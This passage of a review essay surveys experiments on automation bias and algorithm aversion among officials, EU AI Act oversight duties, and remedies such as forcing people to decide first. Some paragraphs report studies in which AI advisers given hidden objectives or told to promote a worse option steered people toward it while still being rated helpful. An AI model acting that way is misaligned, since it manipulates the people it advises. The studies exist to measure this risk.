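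A ministry could adapt the idea to technical choices by giving a panel of analysts the best case for each option. If the panel splits evenly but nine in ten analysts using the agent choose the same option, the agent is settling a question on which informed experts are divided.

### What Italian policymakers say they prefer

Few experiments have been done on officials themselves. Burlacu, in *GenAI*, reports one in which 813 Italian policymakers chose between ways of producing an evidence review on a public policy. Experts could write the review, AI could write it alone, or AI could write it and experts check it. The options also differed in cost and delivery time. This method, a discrete choice experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature matters from the trade-offs people make.

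The policymakers strongly resisted reviews by AI alone, even after Burlacu accounted for savings in time and money. At the same cost and speed, they preferred AI with expert review to either AI or experts alone. Participants who read that researchers had validated the AI for this kind of work were more willing to accept it, with or without expert review, than those who read that it was a general-purpose model. Attitudes to AI affected these preferences, while gender and institutional role did not.

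This is only partly algorithm aversion. At least some of the officials' resistance to AI reviews seems to have been reasonable doubt about quality, because a statement about validation made a difference. It should have made little difference if they disliked the reviews just because a machine had written them. Their preference for combining AI with experts over using experts alone also shows that they saw some benefit in AI.

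But the policymakers chose between descriptions and never read a review, so the experiment does not show whether they would notice a poor one or give less weight to its conclusions. They may also expect too much of expert review. In Anthropic's trial, an expert was in charge throughout, and the agent still settled most of the open questions. A reviewer who receives a finished text might be more critical because it is someone else's work, but she might also see even fewer of the choices behind it, such as which studies the AI left out.

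Interviews suggest that officials' everyday use of AI is less orderly than survey options imply. *The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations* (Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues, 2026), a report for the European Commission's research service, found that civil servants switch between official and commercial tools according to convenience, often outside formal channels. They use them for tasks including drafting, summaries and analysis, and many worry about relying on them too much. An official could therefore prefer expert-reviewed evidence but still paste an unreviewed AI summary into a briefing an hour before a meeting. Such a gap between preference and behaviour is plausible, but the report did not measure it.

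Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues that measured both how AI advisers affected people's choices and how helpful people found them. In it, 233 members of the general public consulted an AI adviser about everyday decisions such as buying a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Some of the advisers had a hidden objective to promote a worse option, and they raised the odds that people preferred it roughly five- to eightfold. Yet in the financial decisions, 87 and 79 per cent of participants called the two kinds of steering adviser helpful, compared with 98 per cent for a neutral one. The somewhat lower ratings show that people were not completely unaware of the difference, but all three advisers would have scored well in a user satisfaction survey.

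### Chatbots against human advisers

Two recent experiments include the human comparison that Anthropic's trial lacks. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, recruited people online, not officials, and asked them to choose between two providers of an index fund. Both funds tracked the same imaginary index. One provider charged less for each purchase, and the other took a smaller share of the savings at the end. For someone who pays in x each period, with a purchase fee of β and a final charge of α (as a share of the total), the payout is proportional to

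(x − β)(1 − α)

The market multiplies both providers' payouts by the same factor, so for almost any amount, one provider is better however the market performs. Suppose provider A charges 1 per purchase and takes 10 per cent at the end, while provider B charges 5 and takes 2 per cent. Before market returns, someone who pays in 30 would get 26.1 from A (29 × 0.90) and 24.5 from B (25 × 0.98), so A is better. Someone who pays in 100 would get 89.1 from A and 93.1 from B, so B is better. Few people can see this at a glance, so advice is useful. Unlike in the farm evaluation, researchers also know who chose correctly.

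A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini promoted either the better provider or the worse one, chosen at random. Compared with people who had no advice, the share of participants who chose correctly was 23.6 percentage points higher when the chatbot promoted the better provider and 29.3 points lower when it promoted the worse one. Telling participants that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice made no detectable difference.

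Human advisers, who earned a commission if the participant chose the provider they promoted, also influenced participants, but less than the bank's chatbot did. When promoting the better provider, the chatbot raised correct choices by 9.9 points more than the human advisers did. When promoting the worse provider, it lowered correct choices by 13.6 points more. Most of the human advisers were laypeople. In an exploratory comparison, those who said they worked as financial advisers influenced participants more than the laypeople did, but still less than the chatbot did.

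This result seems to conflict with the Dutch and American experiments, in which people followed a machine about as often as a human adviser, or less often. The difference probably comes from what the participants read. In the school-board and aircraft tasks, the advice was identical apart from its source, while Greubel and colleagues let the chatbot and the humans write their own messages. The chatbot may therefore have had more influence because its messages contained better arguments, not because people trust machines more than humans.

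The transcripts offer some support for this. The chatbot and the human advisers exchanged similar numbers of messages, used similar arguments and made clear recommendations about equally often, but the chatbot's replies were longer and scored higher for persuasiveness. Those scores statistically explained much of the gap in influence. However, GPT-5 mini assigned the scores and also wrote the chatbot's messages, so it may have favoured its own style. To separate the quality of the argument from the effect of the source, researchers would have to give some participants the chatbot's messages under a human name.

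*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, also found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Neither this experiment nor Greubel's studied officials at work. Officials may be harder to persuade because they can consult colleagues, sleep on a decision and read opposing memos, and may have to defend their choice to a minister. However, lobbyists could use a good chatbot to write those opposing memos too.

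### Losing the willingness to say "I don't know"

When a minister asks how many people a new border rule would deter, an official's best advice may be that nobody knows, because the evidence does not support any figure. A chatbot asked the same question will usually give a figure.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested how being offered an answer affects people's willingness to admit ignorance. The 3,132 participants were members of the public recruited online, not officials, and the questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question.

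In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36 per cent of the questions, and people who could consult the AI declined 6 per cent. In a repeat with recorded AI answers, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. In later experiments, participants in the paid groups earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. These are the results from an experiment with 843 people in which a reminder of the payments accompanied every question. The share of wrong answers is 100 per cent minus the shares of correct and declined answers.

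| | Declined to answer | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Correct answers fell from 28 to 11 per cent when the AI was available, so some people must have given up answers they would have got right alone. In a separate experiment without payment, the AI also raised average confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

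Payment helped a little. Paid participants with AI available asked for its advice less often than unpaid ones (4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3), declined somewhat more often and gave more correct answers. In an earlier experiment that mentioned the payments only once, paid participants declined no more often than unpaid ones. Even with constant reminders, someone with AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions at the rates in the table, compared with about 3 cents for someone without it.

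When AI advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines, people declined to answer 1 per cent of questions without payment and 7 per cent with payment. Without AI, they declined 35 and 39 per cent. Officials are in much the same position when their software suggests an answer before they have thought about the question, though the stakes are higher for them.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the certainty people require before they commit themselves. Their data also fit a simpler explanation, that people thought the AI was probably right. A correct answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10 cents, so answering was worthwhile whenever the chance of being correct was above one half. Paid participants with access to AI put their confidence at about 74 out of 100, which made answering sensible given what they believed. Their confidence was misplaced,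 but they could not have known that the researchers had picked questions to defeat the model. Stronger models often got most of these questions right, so people who had found chatbots reliable on similar subjects had some reason to trust this one.

The two explanations call for different responses. If people trust the AI too much, showing them where it fails should make them more willing to decline to answer. If any fluent answer makes people less cautious, they might still commit to an answer they have good reason to doubt. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations. They had no human adviser, so a confident friend with a false memory of the film might have had the same effect. They also did not include an AI that sometimes declined to answer, which would show whether people give up their doubts because they are using a machine or because this machine never expressed any.

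## Human oversight as a legal safeguard, and a test of it

Lawmakers often respond to the risk of bad AI advice by requiring a person to review it. The European Union's AI Act makes this oversight compulsory for "high-risk" systems, which include many that governments use in education, migration and access to essential services. The Act also identifies the reviewer's bias as a danger. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, write that to their knowledge the Act is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly.

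### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 contains the main oversight rules. Its current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help overseers stay aware that they may rely on the output automatically or too heavily, a tendency the article calls automation bias. This definition is broader than the psychological one because it includes such reliance even when there is no evidence against the output.

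The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities.

Article 14 binds the provider, usually the company that develops the system. A welfare office that uses the system is a deployer. According to VDE, a German technology association, that term covers public authorities. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not mention automation bias.

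These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary of recent changes to the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive fields such as employment and migration, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems already in use before the new dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits office already running a risk model could therefore have until August 2030 to comply.

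Data-protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. In its SCHUFA ruling on credit scores, the EU's highest court held that a score can itself count as such a decision if the final decision depends decisively on it. Having a person merely approve the score therefore does not necessarily avoid this rule.

### Hiring and lending with a fair or a discriminatory system

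The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested whether human reviewers prevent discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany play applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes. In a separate task, they received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back.

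The researchers used these results to train models that predicted which applicants would do well. The fair models used age, education, income and a score from a questionnaire that stood in for an interview. The discriminatory models also used gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in the same two countries chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Personnel staff earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower had repaid more. About a third had no AI advice. The others saw grades for each applicant from either the fair or the discriminatory system. The researchers told them which system they had, and warned those with the discriminatory one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

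Participants followed both systems about equally often. Without AI, they tended to favour women over men and Germans over Italians. The fair system removed the gender bias, but German participants still favoured German applicants. The discriminatory system produced a bias against women, mainly among male participants, and increased the bias against Italians.

It is unclear why the fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. The system ignored both characteristics, and participants could see both on the screen. But they rated nationality as more important than gender, so they may have been less willing to set it aside.

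Gaudeul and colleagues' *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), a conference paper on the same experiment, concludes that participants followed the discriminatory system more often when it shared their preferences. That would be selective adherence, but another of the paper's results counts against it. Participants' preferences influenced their choices about as much with advice as without it. The influence should have been stronger with advice if people had followed it mainly when it suited them. Ordinary discrimination plus a small effect of the advice fits this result better.

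### How 55 per cent can mean "largely ignored"

EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), the Commission's own account of the study, reports that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". When one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Because there were only two applicants, someone who ignored the advice and chose at random would agree with it half the time.

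If participants would have chosen the higher-graded applicant half the time without advice, the advice changed about 5 choices in 100, or a tenth of those that would otherwise have gone against it. The true share could differ somewhat from a tenth, because participants and the systems favoured some of the same qualities, such as a good interview. In Anthropic's trial with professional analysts, the corresponding share was about 72 per cent.

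Advice with only a small influence can still discriminate if it always favours the same group. Suppose personnel officers make 1,000 choices between a man and a woman, and without advice would choose the woman 510 times. A system that always recommends the man, and changes 50 choices in his favour, reduces that to 460. If the employer had followed the system automatically, it would have hired no women. The officers block most of the discrimination in this example, but only because they ignore most advice, and they would ignore a fair system's advice just as often.

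Ignoring the advice cost the participants money. The table compares the applicants they chose with those the system recommended.

| | Applicants chosen | Applicants recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, discriminatory system | 59.9 sums | 64.8 sums |
| Hiring, fair system | 59.9 sums | 61.2 sums |
| Lending, discriminatory system | 109.8 units repaid | 119.8 units repaid |
| Lending, fair system | 107.2 units repaid | 114.9 units repaid |

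Participants without AI did about as well as those with it, and no better than if they had picked applicants at random. Those with AI therefore under-relied on the fair system, although in hiring the loss was only about one sum. Rejecting the discriminatory system is harder to call a mistake, since an employer who followed it would earn more partly by treating women and Italians worse. A real office may also gain less from following either system, because the models were recommending people from the same group whose results had trained them and would probably predict less well for new applicants.

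The conference paper attributes the low adherence to algorithm aversion. This is true only in the loose sense of rejecting useful machine advice. No participant received the same grades from a person, so the study cannot show whether participants would have followed human advice more closely.

Participants also had little insight into their own reliance on the AI, since those who said they had relied on it were no more likely to have followed it. Participants given the discriminatory system rated it as fair as others rated the fair system, even though the researchers had explained what it did. An agency could therefore learn very little by asking its staff whether they relied too much on a system or whether it seemed fair.

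### From banks and personnel offices to public agencies

The 55 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often officials follow advice. Participants judged strangers on six facts, had money at stake and never had to explain a choice to the person they rejected. Officials usually have a fuller file, must give reasons and make decisions that someone can challenge. No single rate applies across government, since agreement was far higher among Spain's police and far lower in the Dutch school-board task.

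The finding that a fair system doesn't make its user fair is more likely to apply to public bodies. They also hire people, and the Kentucky bail records suggest that officials' overrides can widen racial gaps. But the Dutch civil servants were no more likely to act on a low score when the teacher had a minority name, so the problem may not appear in every office.

The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals afterwards. The interviewees generally put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and did not want to challenge company guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system, and for feedback on whether decisions had turned out well. This loyalty could have different effects in government. A tax official who sees equal treatment as her duty may resist a biased model, while one whose managers demand a crackdown on fraud may accept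 it.

### Green's argument that oversight legitimises flawed systems

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that they give a false sense of security.

1. Governments want to use algorithms that may be inaccurate or biased, and human oversight policies allow this if a person reviews the output.
2. People are unable to do the reviewing that these policies expect of them.
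3. The algorithm's faults therefore go on affecting decisions.
4. The promise of review still makes the algorithm seem safe enough to adopt, and lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility for the harm it causes.

If all four are true, requiring oversight makes flawed systems easier to adopt without fixing them.

The second premise is too strong as a general claim. The Joint Research Centre's participants were poor overseers, but the researchers had deliberately given the models only information that the participants could also see, so an overseer could only weigh the same few facts differently. Allegheny County's caseworkers, who had their own sources of information, often made the right decision when the displayed score was wrong.

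Independent information matters because it determines which cases a reviewer overrides. Suppose a system is right on 90 of 100 files, and two officials each override it on 8. The first has documents that expose 6 of the system's 10 errors but mislead her about 2 of its correct results, so she decides 94 files correctly. The second has only the information the system used and in effect overrides at random. He corrects about 1 error and introduces about 7, which leaves about 84 files right, fewer than the 90 he would have got right by accepting every recommendation.

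Information isn't enough by itself, though. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, even though they too had information it lacked. The second premise is easier to defend as the claim that many people review badly and that an oversight rule doesn't identify them.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, calls oversight effective only if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes" (EDPS, 2025), a definition meant to exclude token review. *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025), a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, lists conditions for this, including access to all the information needed to evaluate a decision and freedom to override it without fear of repercussions. These conditions would rule out the worst arrangements, but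 an office that meets them all still won't know whether its reviewers improve decisions unless it measures the results.

The fourth premise does not depend entirely on the second. A reviewer who catches half of a system's errors might make the public tolerate a system that the agency should never have bought. Manual review gave Dutch families little protection in the childcare benefits scandal. Experiments on reviewers can't show whether the promise of review made the risk model easier to adopt, because that is a historical question. The SCHUFA ruling offers some protection against the danger that human review will make a bad system acceptable, because the court looked at what actually determined the decision, even though a person had formally made it.

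Oversight may also have purposes other than catching errors. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness*, identify two. Oversight gives the affected person a human to hold to account, and it lets someone consider circumstances that the system ignores. A mother who missed a payment because she was in hospital has good reason to want such a person, even if reviewers don't improve accuracy on average. But accountability is fair only if the reviewer has the time and power to decide differently. Otherwise the reviewer takes the blame for a decision that the agency and its supplier had largely settled, as Green warns.

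Green would instead place the burden on institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The agency could proceed only if the public then reviewed and approved its case through a democratic process.

This is a better test than assuming that oversight works, but evidence is difficult to get. Even the Wisconsin bail trial could not establish whether the score improved the decisions it changed. If agencies had to prove a benefit first, they might never adopt useful tools such as the one in Colorado. If they could proceed on weak evidence, the false sense of security would return. Ljungholm (2026) argues that the public bodies that check the agencies lack the training and resources to verify how complex algorithms work, and wants governments to equip them for real technical audits.

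A possible compromise is to let an agency start once it has reasonable evidence, but require it to keep testing. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* calls for continuous, rigorous assessment of whether human control works, and warns that without such assessment, oversight could make things worse for the people affected.

### Can anyone enforce a duty to be aware?

Ruschemeier and Hondrich (2024), in *Automation bias in public administration*, criticise the sharp line that the law draws between automated and human decisions. When an official over-relies on a recommendation, the decision is formally human but largely automated in substance. They warn that a support system could make decisions worse overall if officials stop engaging with the case. The evidence from Dutch officials gives little sign that such deference is the norm, but the objection to the sharp line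 doesn't depend on how common it is. The score changed only a few of the Wisconsin commissioner's decisions, and a rule with just two categories cannot describe that partial influence.

Laux and Ruschemeier examine how Article 14 would work in practice and find that the Act makes providers responsible for awareness of automation bias, although deployers control many of its causes. A software company can redesign a screen or write a warning, but it can't reduce a caseworker's daily load from 40 files to 20. They therefore argue that courts should read Article 26 as giving deployers a similar duty, since an overseer can hardly have the necessary competence and support without knowing about the bias. This reading is plausible, but Article 26 does not state it.

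Laux and Ruschemeier reject the interpretation that providers can meet the duty just by displaying a notice, because Article 14 requires effective oversight and a measure that leaves people unaware has failed. Even awareness may not be enough, since Skitka's students knew that their computer aid could be wrong and still followed most of its false instructions. Warnings may also lead people to reject good advice, and Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act does not name this opposite bias.

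A violation would be difficult to prove because awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad decision cannot show that automation bias caused it. A court could order an experiment that recreated the office's working conditions, but this would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier think the most practical evidence is an expert's review of the records, including how long each decision took. If an official approved a twenty-page file in four seconds, she clearly didn't read it. But the records would not show whether she trusted the system too much or had 300 more files to finish that day, and only the workload would be plainly her employer's fault.

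Courts would also often lack a correct answer to compare with the overseer's decision. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow the example of a provider that promises its hiring system will select people from every group at no less than 80 per cent of the rate for the most successful group. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which breaches the promise, but selecting one more woman would make the rates equal. An overseer who accepts the list may have deferred to the system, or she may have decided that a difference of one person is not evidence of unfairness. European discrimination law does not bind her to the provider's threshold, so a court could not treat the breach as proof that she was biased in favour of the system.

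The Act also lets providers exempt some systems from the high-risk rules based on their own risk assessment, for instance if a system is not meant to influence a completed human assessment without proper review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that, because of automation bias, a system intended to support decisions can end up making them. Their concern applies less to risk scores for individuals, because the Act does not allow this exemption for systems that profile people.

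Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards under the Act should refer to current research on how people interact with AI, covering algorithm aversion as well as automation bias. A provider would then have to keep up with findings about which measures work, and a regulator could check the provider's design against those findings. This would be easier to enforce than a duty concerning someone's state of mind. But it would require evidence on which measures reduce one kind of error without increasing the other, and Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that the causes and remedies are still uncertain.

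## Experiments that try to reduce the biases

To meet the standards that Laux and Ruschemeier want, remedies would have to stop officials from accepting bad advice without teaching them to reject good advice. Researchers have tried having people decide before seeing the advice, explaining the advice, making corrections easier or harder, holding people responsible, warning them about errors, and telling them afterwards whether the advice was right. Selten and colleagues tested explanations on police officers, but the participants in the other experiments were mostly students and online workers.

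### Making people think first

A *cognitive forcing function* is a design that interrupts a quick judgement so that the person has to think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and rules that make a doctor consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

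*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested three such designs on 199 online workers in the United States. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a lower-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75 per cent of the photographs. The first design made people choose before they saw the AI's suggestion and then let them revise. The second made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button. For comparison, other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

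When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64 per cent of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 48 per cent of the time with one of the three designs. The share who removed the right ingredient rose from 8 to 27 per cent. People without AI chose correctly 49 per cent of the time on the same photographs, so the designs undid a little less than half of the harm caused by the wrong suggestions. On a stricter measure, which also counted the replacement ingredient, people followed wrong suggestions 26 per cent of the time with the designs and 30 per cent without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

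Across all the photographs, people removed the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with the designs and 56 per cent without them. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the photographs, the improvement on those should have raised the total by almost 5 points. It rose by only about 1 point, probably because people did worse where the AI was right. The published averages imply that they chose correctly in about 67 per cent of these cases with the designs and 72 per cent without them. This estimate is rough, and the fall may be partly chance, but the benefits officer who grew suspicious after a warning also did better where the AI was wrong and worse where it was right.

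Participants found the system more complicated with the designs. When the AI was wrong, people did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so a department that chose its software by staff survey might drop the versions that best helped staff catch errors. Buçinca and colleagues also warn that the designs mostly helped people who enjoy hard thinking, but their evidence for this is mixed. Only those people clearly improved on the stricter measure. However, when the AI's advice was wrong, correct choices of which ingredient to remove rose by 21 points among them and by 17 points among the rest.

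Making an estimate before seeing the risk score raised accuracy in a 2019 follow-up to the *Disparate Interactions* experiment. In the follow-up, which compared several ways of presenting the score, 1,156 online workers estimated the chance that defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial. On a scale where 0 is the accuracy of people without a score and 1 is the accuracy of the model alone, people who saw the score alongside the file reached 0.46. Those who made their own estimate first and revised it after seeing the score reached 0.60. In a similar task about loan defaults, with 732 workers, the figures were 0.68 and 0.82. These gains were statistically significant but small in absolute terms, because people without a score were nearly as accurate as the model.

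Across the formats, groups that matched the model's figure more often were more accurate, so resisting the model does not explain the gains. People who decided first also made better first estimates than people who never saw a score, probably because they learned from the score on each case before moving to the next. Deciding first also narrowed a racial gap. People who saw the score alongside the file put Black defendants' risk 2.3 percentage points higher than white defendants', relative to the model's figures. Among those who decided first, the gap was 0.6 points, small enough to be due to chance.

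The effect of deciding first therefore seems to depend on the AI system. In the meal task, the AI missed an ingredient that people could see in the photograph, and people who had already looked for it were harder to mislead. The risk model was usually more accurate than the people using it, so they did better when they moved their estimates towards the model's.

Deciding before seeing an algorithm's advice may also become a less useful check over time. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), when people saw an algorithm's risk assessment after every first estimate, their first estimates began to resemble the algorithm's. This effect was weaker among people who received advice on only some of their cases. If an office showed staff the algorithm's assessment on every file, their first opinions could therefore stop being independent of it, even if they always wrote those opinions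 down before seeing it.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Explanations are a popular remedy, although Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit when they pooled experiments in 2024. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a reason. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they would gain from it, and that most explanations take about as much effort to check as the advice itself. A simple inequality expresses the idea. Checking is worthwhile for the person deciding if

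q × d × L > c

where q is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that checking would reveal the mistake, L is what the mistake would cost that person, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose the system advising a benefits officer is wrong on one file in ten, a check reveals 80 per cent of its mistakes, and each uncaught mistake leads to an hour of his time on an appeal. Checking then saves him an average of 4.8 minutes per file (0.1 × 0.8 × 60), so he will do a check that takes three minutes but skip one that takes 15. If the system's error rate falls to one file in fifty, checking saves him less than a minute per file, and he will skip even the three-minute check. He is counting only his own time, although a wrong decision mostly harms the family whose file it is.

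To test this account, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked 340 online workers which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted, which ran through a wall when the AI was wrong. The highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest ones, which took the most effort to solve alone. In an exploratory analysis, it also improved accuracy there.

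Written directions ("left, up, right") described the same path but did no better than the advice alone, because following them took so much work. Another version was much easier to check because the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. That group is very small, but the result is unsurprising, since the colour made the mistake obvious.

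Government decisions seldom allow such a clear check. If software shows the benefits officer that a score is high because of odd bank deposits, he learns what the model used but not whether the deposits are innocent. He would save more effort if the software opened the bank statement at those deposits, next to the loan agreement that explains them. Selten and colleagues likewise gave police officers reasons but nothing to verify, and the reasons had no clear effect on trust. In the 2019 experiment on risk scores, listing the features that raised or lowered the score did not significantly improve predictions either.

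The people in an experiment may matter as much as the explanation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared studies that disagreed about whether users of explainable AI show automation bias. The four studies that found no bias all gave experts tasks from their own field. Three more did the same and found much weaker evidence of bias than the remaining studies, which used online workers or gave experts unfamiliar tasks. (The survey lists nine studies that found bias but describes ten, so the counts don't quite add up.) Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants accepted the advice because they had no incentive to review it properly.

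This is encouraging for officials who know their work, but the type of task could also explain part of the pattern. Most of the studies that found bias asked for predictions, which are harder than judgements about the present, and many government risk scores are predictions too. Expertise also doesn't guarantee protection from bias, since the pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire message were experts on a familiar task.

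### When a correction takes more work

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the annotation experiment with 2,784 people that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, directly tested the effect of extra effort. Online workers checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports, but that the researchers had prepared themselves. Half of the participants only had to mark wrong figures, while the other half also had to type in the correct ones.

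People who had to type in the right figure made fewer corrections. They let more wrong figures through, the result the safety report cites, but they also rejected fewer right ones. They were no less accurate overall, at 68 per cent against 66 per cent for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the participants' characteristics.

Whether such a shift helps depends on how often the system is wrong. Beck and colleagues measured performance on seven figures, of which four were wrong, a far higher share than most offices would tolerate. Suppose the extra work makes people miss 3 percentage points more of the wrong figures. Accuracy in this experiment would stay level only if they also rejected 4 percentage points fewer of the right ones. In an office whose system is right on 90 files out of 100, the same changes would lead people to accept 3.6 more right recommendations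 and only 0.3 more wrong ones.

By this calculation, requiring officials to justify each override could improve decisions where the system is accurate and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. In child protection they usually aren't, because a missed danger can lead to a death.

Participants would have missed some errors however hard they tried. They caught 82 per cent of figures with mistakes such as swapped digits and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of figures that broke the task's rules about what to count. Spotting these required understanding the rules. Training should help people catch such errors, although the comparison of West Point cadets with the public could not show that it does.

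Paying participants for accuracy has had mixed results. In an annotation task, Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, but the offer had no meaningful effect. Vasconcelos and colleagues found less over-reliance when each correct maze earned 50 cents rather than one cent. Their participants were sure to be paid for a correct maze, whereas few in the annotation task could expect to win the bonus. In the film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, payment helped only a little, and participants had no way to look up the answer.

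### Responsibility and warnings

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used simulated flights again in 2000 to test whether responsibility reduces automation bias. According to the summary in *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), people held responsible for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, checked the computer's advice more. Those responsible for overall performance also made better decisions. These results give no reason to expect the same benefit for an official whose managers instead hold her responsible for how many files she closes each day.

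In a companion experiment, two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. This suggests that the AI Act's requirement for two people to confirm a match from a facial recognition system may not reduce the bias, although the Act requires them to do so separately, and the crews worked together.

Kupfer and colleagues tested whether a written notice could have a similar effect. The 93 people whose results they analysed, mostly psychology students, acted as personnel officers. For each of two jobs, they chose the best five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated them. The ratings contained three deliberate errors per job, which participants could find only by opening an applicant's details. One group received basic instructions. Another also read that similar systems made errors and that they had to verify the ratings. A third read that data-protection law made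 them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasoning.

The warning about errors led to more checking. For the first job, warned participants opened about 15 detailed pages, compared with 8 in the group with basic instructions. But they did not choose clearly better applicants. They picked an average of 4.39 of the five best candidates for each job, compared with 4.10 for the first job and 4.46 for the second in the basic group. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit. For the first job, a simple calculation gives a 95 per cent interval for the difference from 0.1 fewer of the best candidates to 0.7 more.

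Warned participants also rated their own decisions higher, at 4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.72. The questionnaire probably caused part of this difference, because it asked whether they had considered all the information as well as whether they had chosen the best applicants. Even so, a company that displayed such a warning to comply with Article 14 might mistake its users' greater satisfaction for better oversight.

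Participants who read the notice about responsibility reported feeling more responsible, but the notice changed neither their checking nor their choices. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people in any experiment expect the researchers to evaluate them, so the comparison group may have felt responsible too. A paragraph about data-protection law is also a weak substitute for a supervisor who will ask about a particular file. The experiment therefore casts more doubt on written notices than on accountability.

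The content of a warning may also matter. In the experiment with crews, participants who learned what automation bias is and were encouraged to verify the computer's advice did better than those who were only prompted to verify it.

### Feedback about who was right

An official who never finds out whether advice was correct has little chance to learn how far to trust it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with chatbots in four experiments, the first with 123 students. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot for up to five minutes each. In the first four discussions, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth discussion showed how much participants trusted the chatbot by then.

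When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, the chatbot with a perfect record persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and the one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 per cent of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent respectively, and the researchers treat the two chatbots as equally persuasive. Participants evidently could not tell from the conversation alone that a chatbot was a bad adviser.

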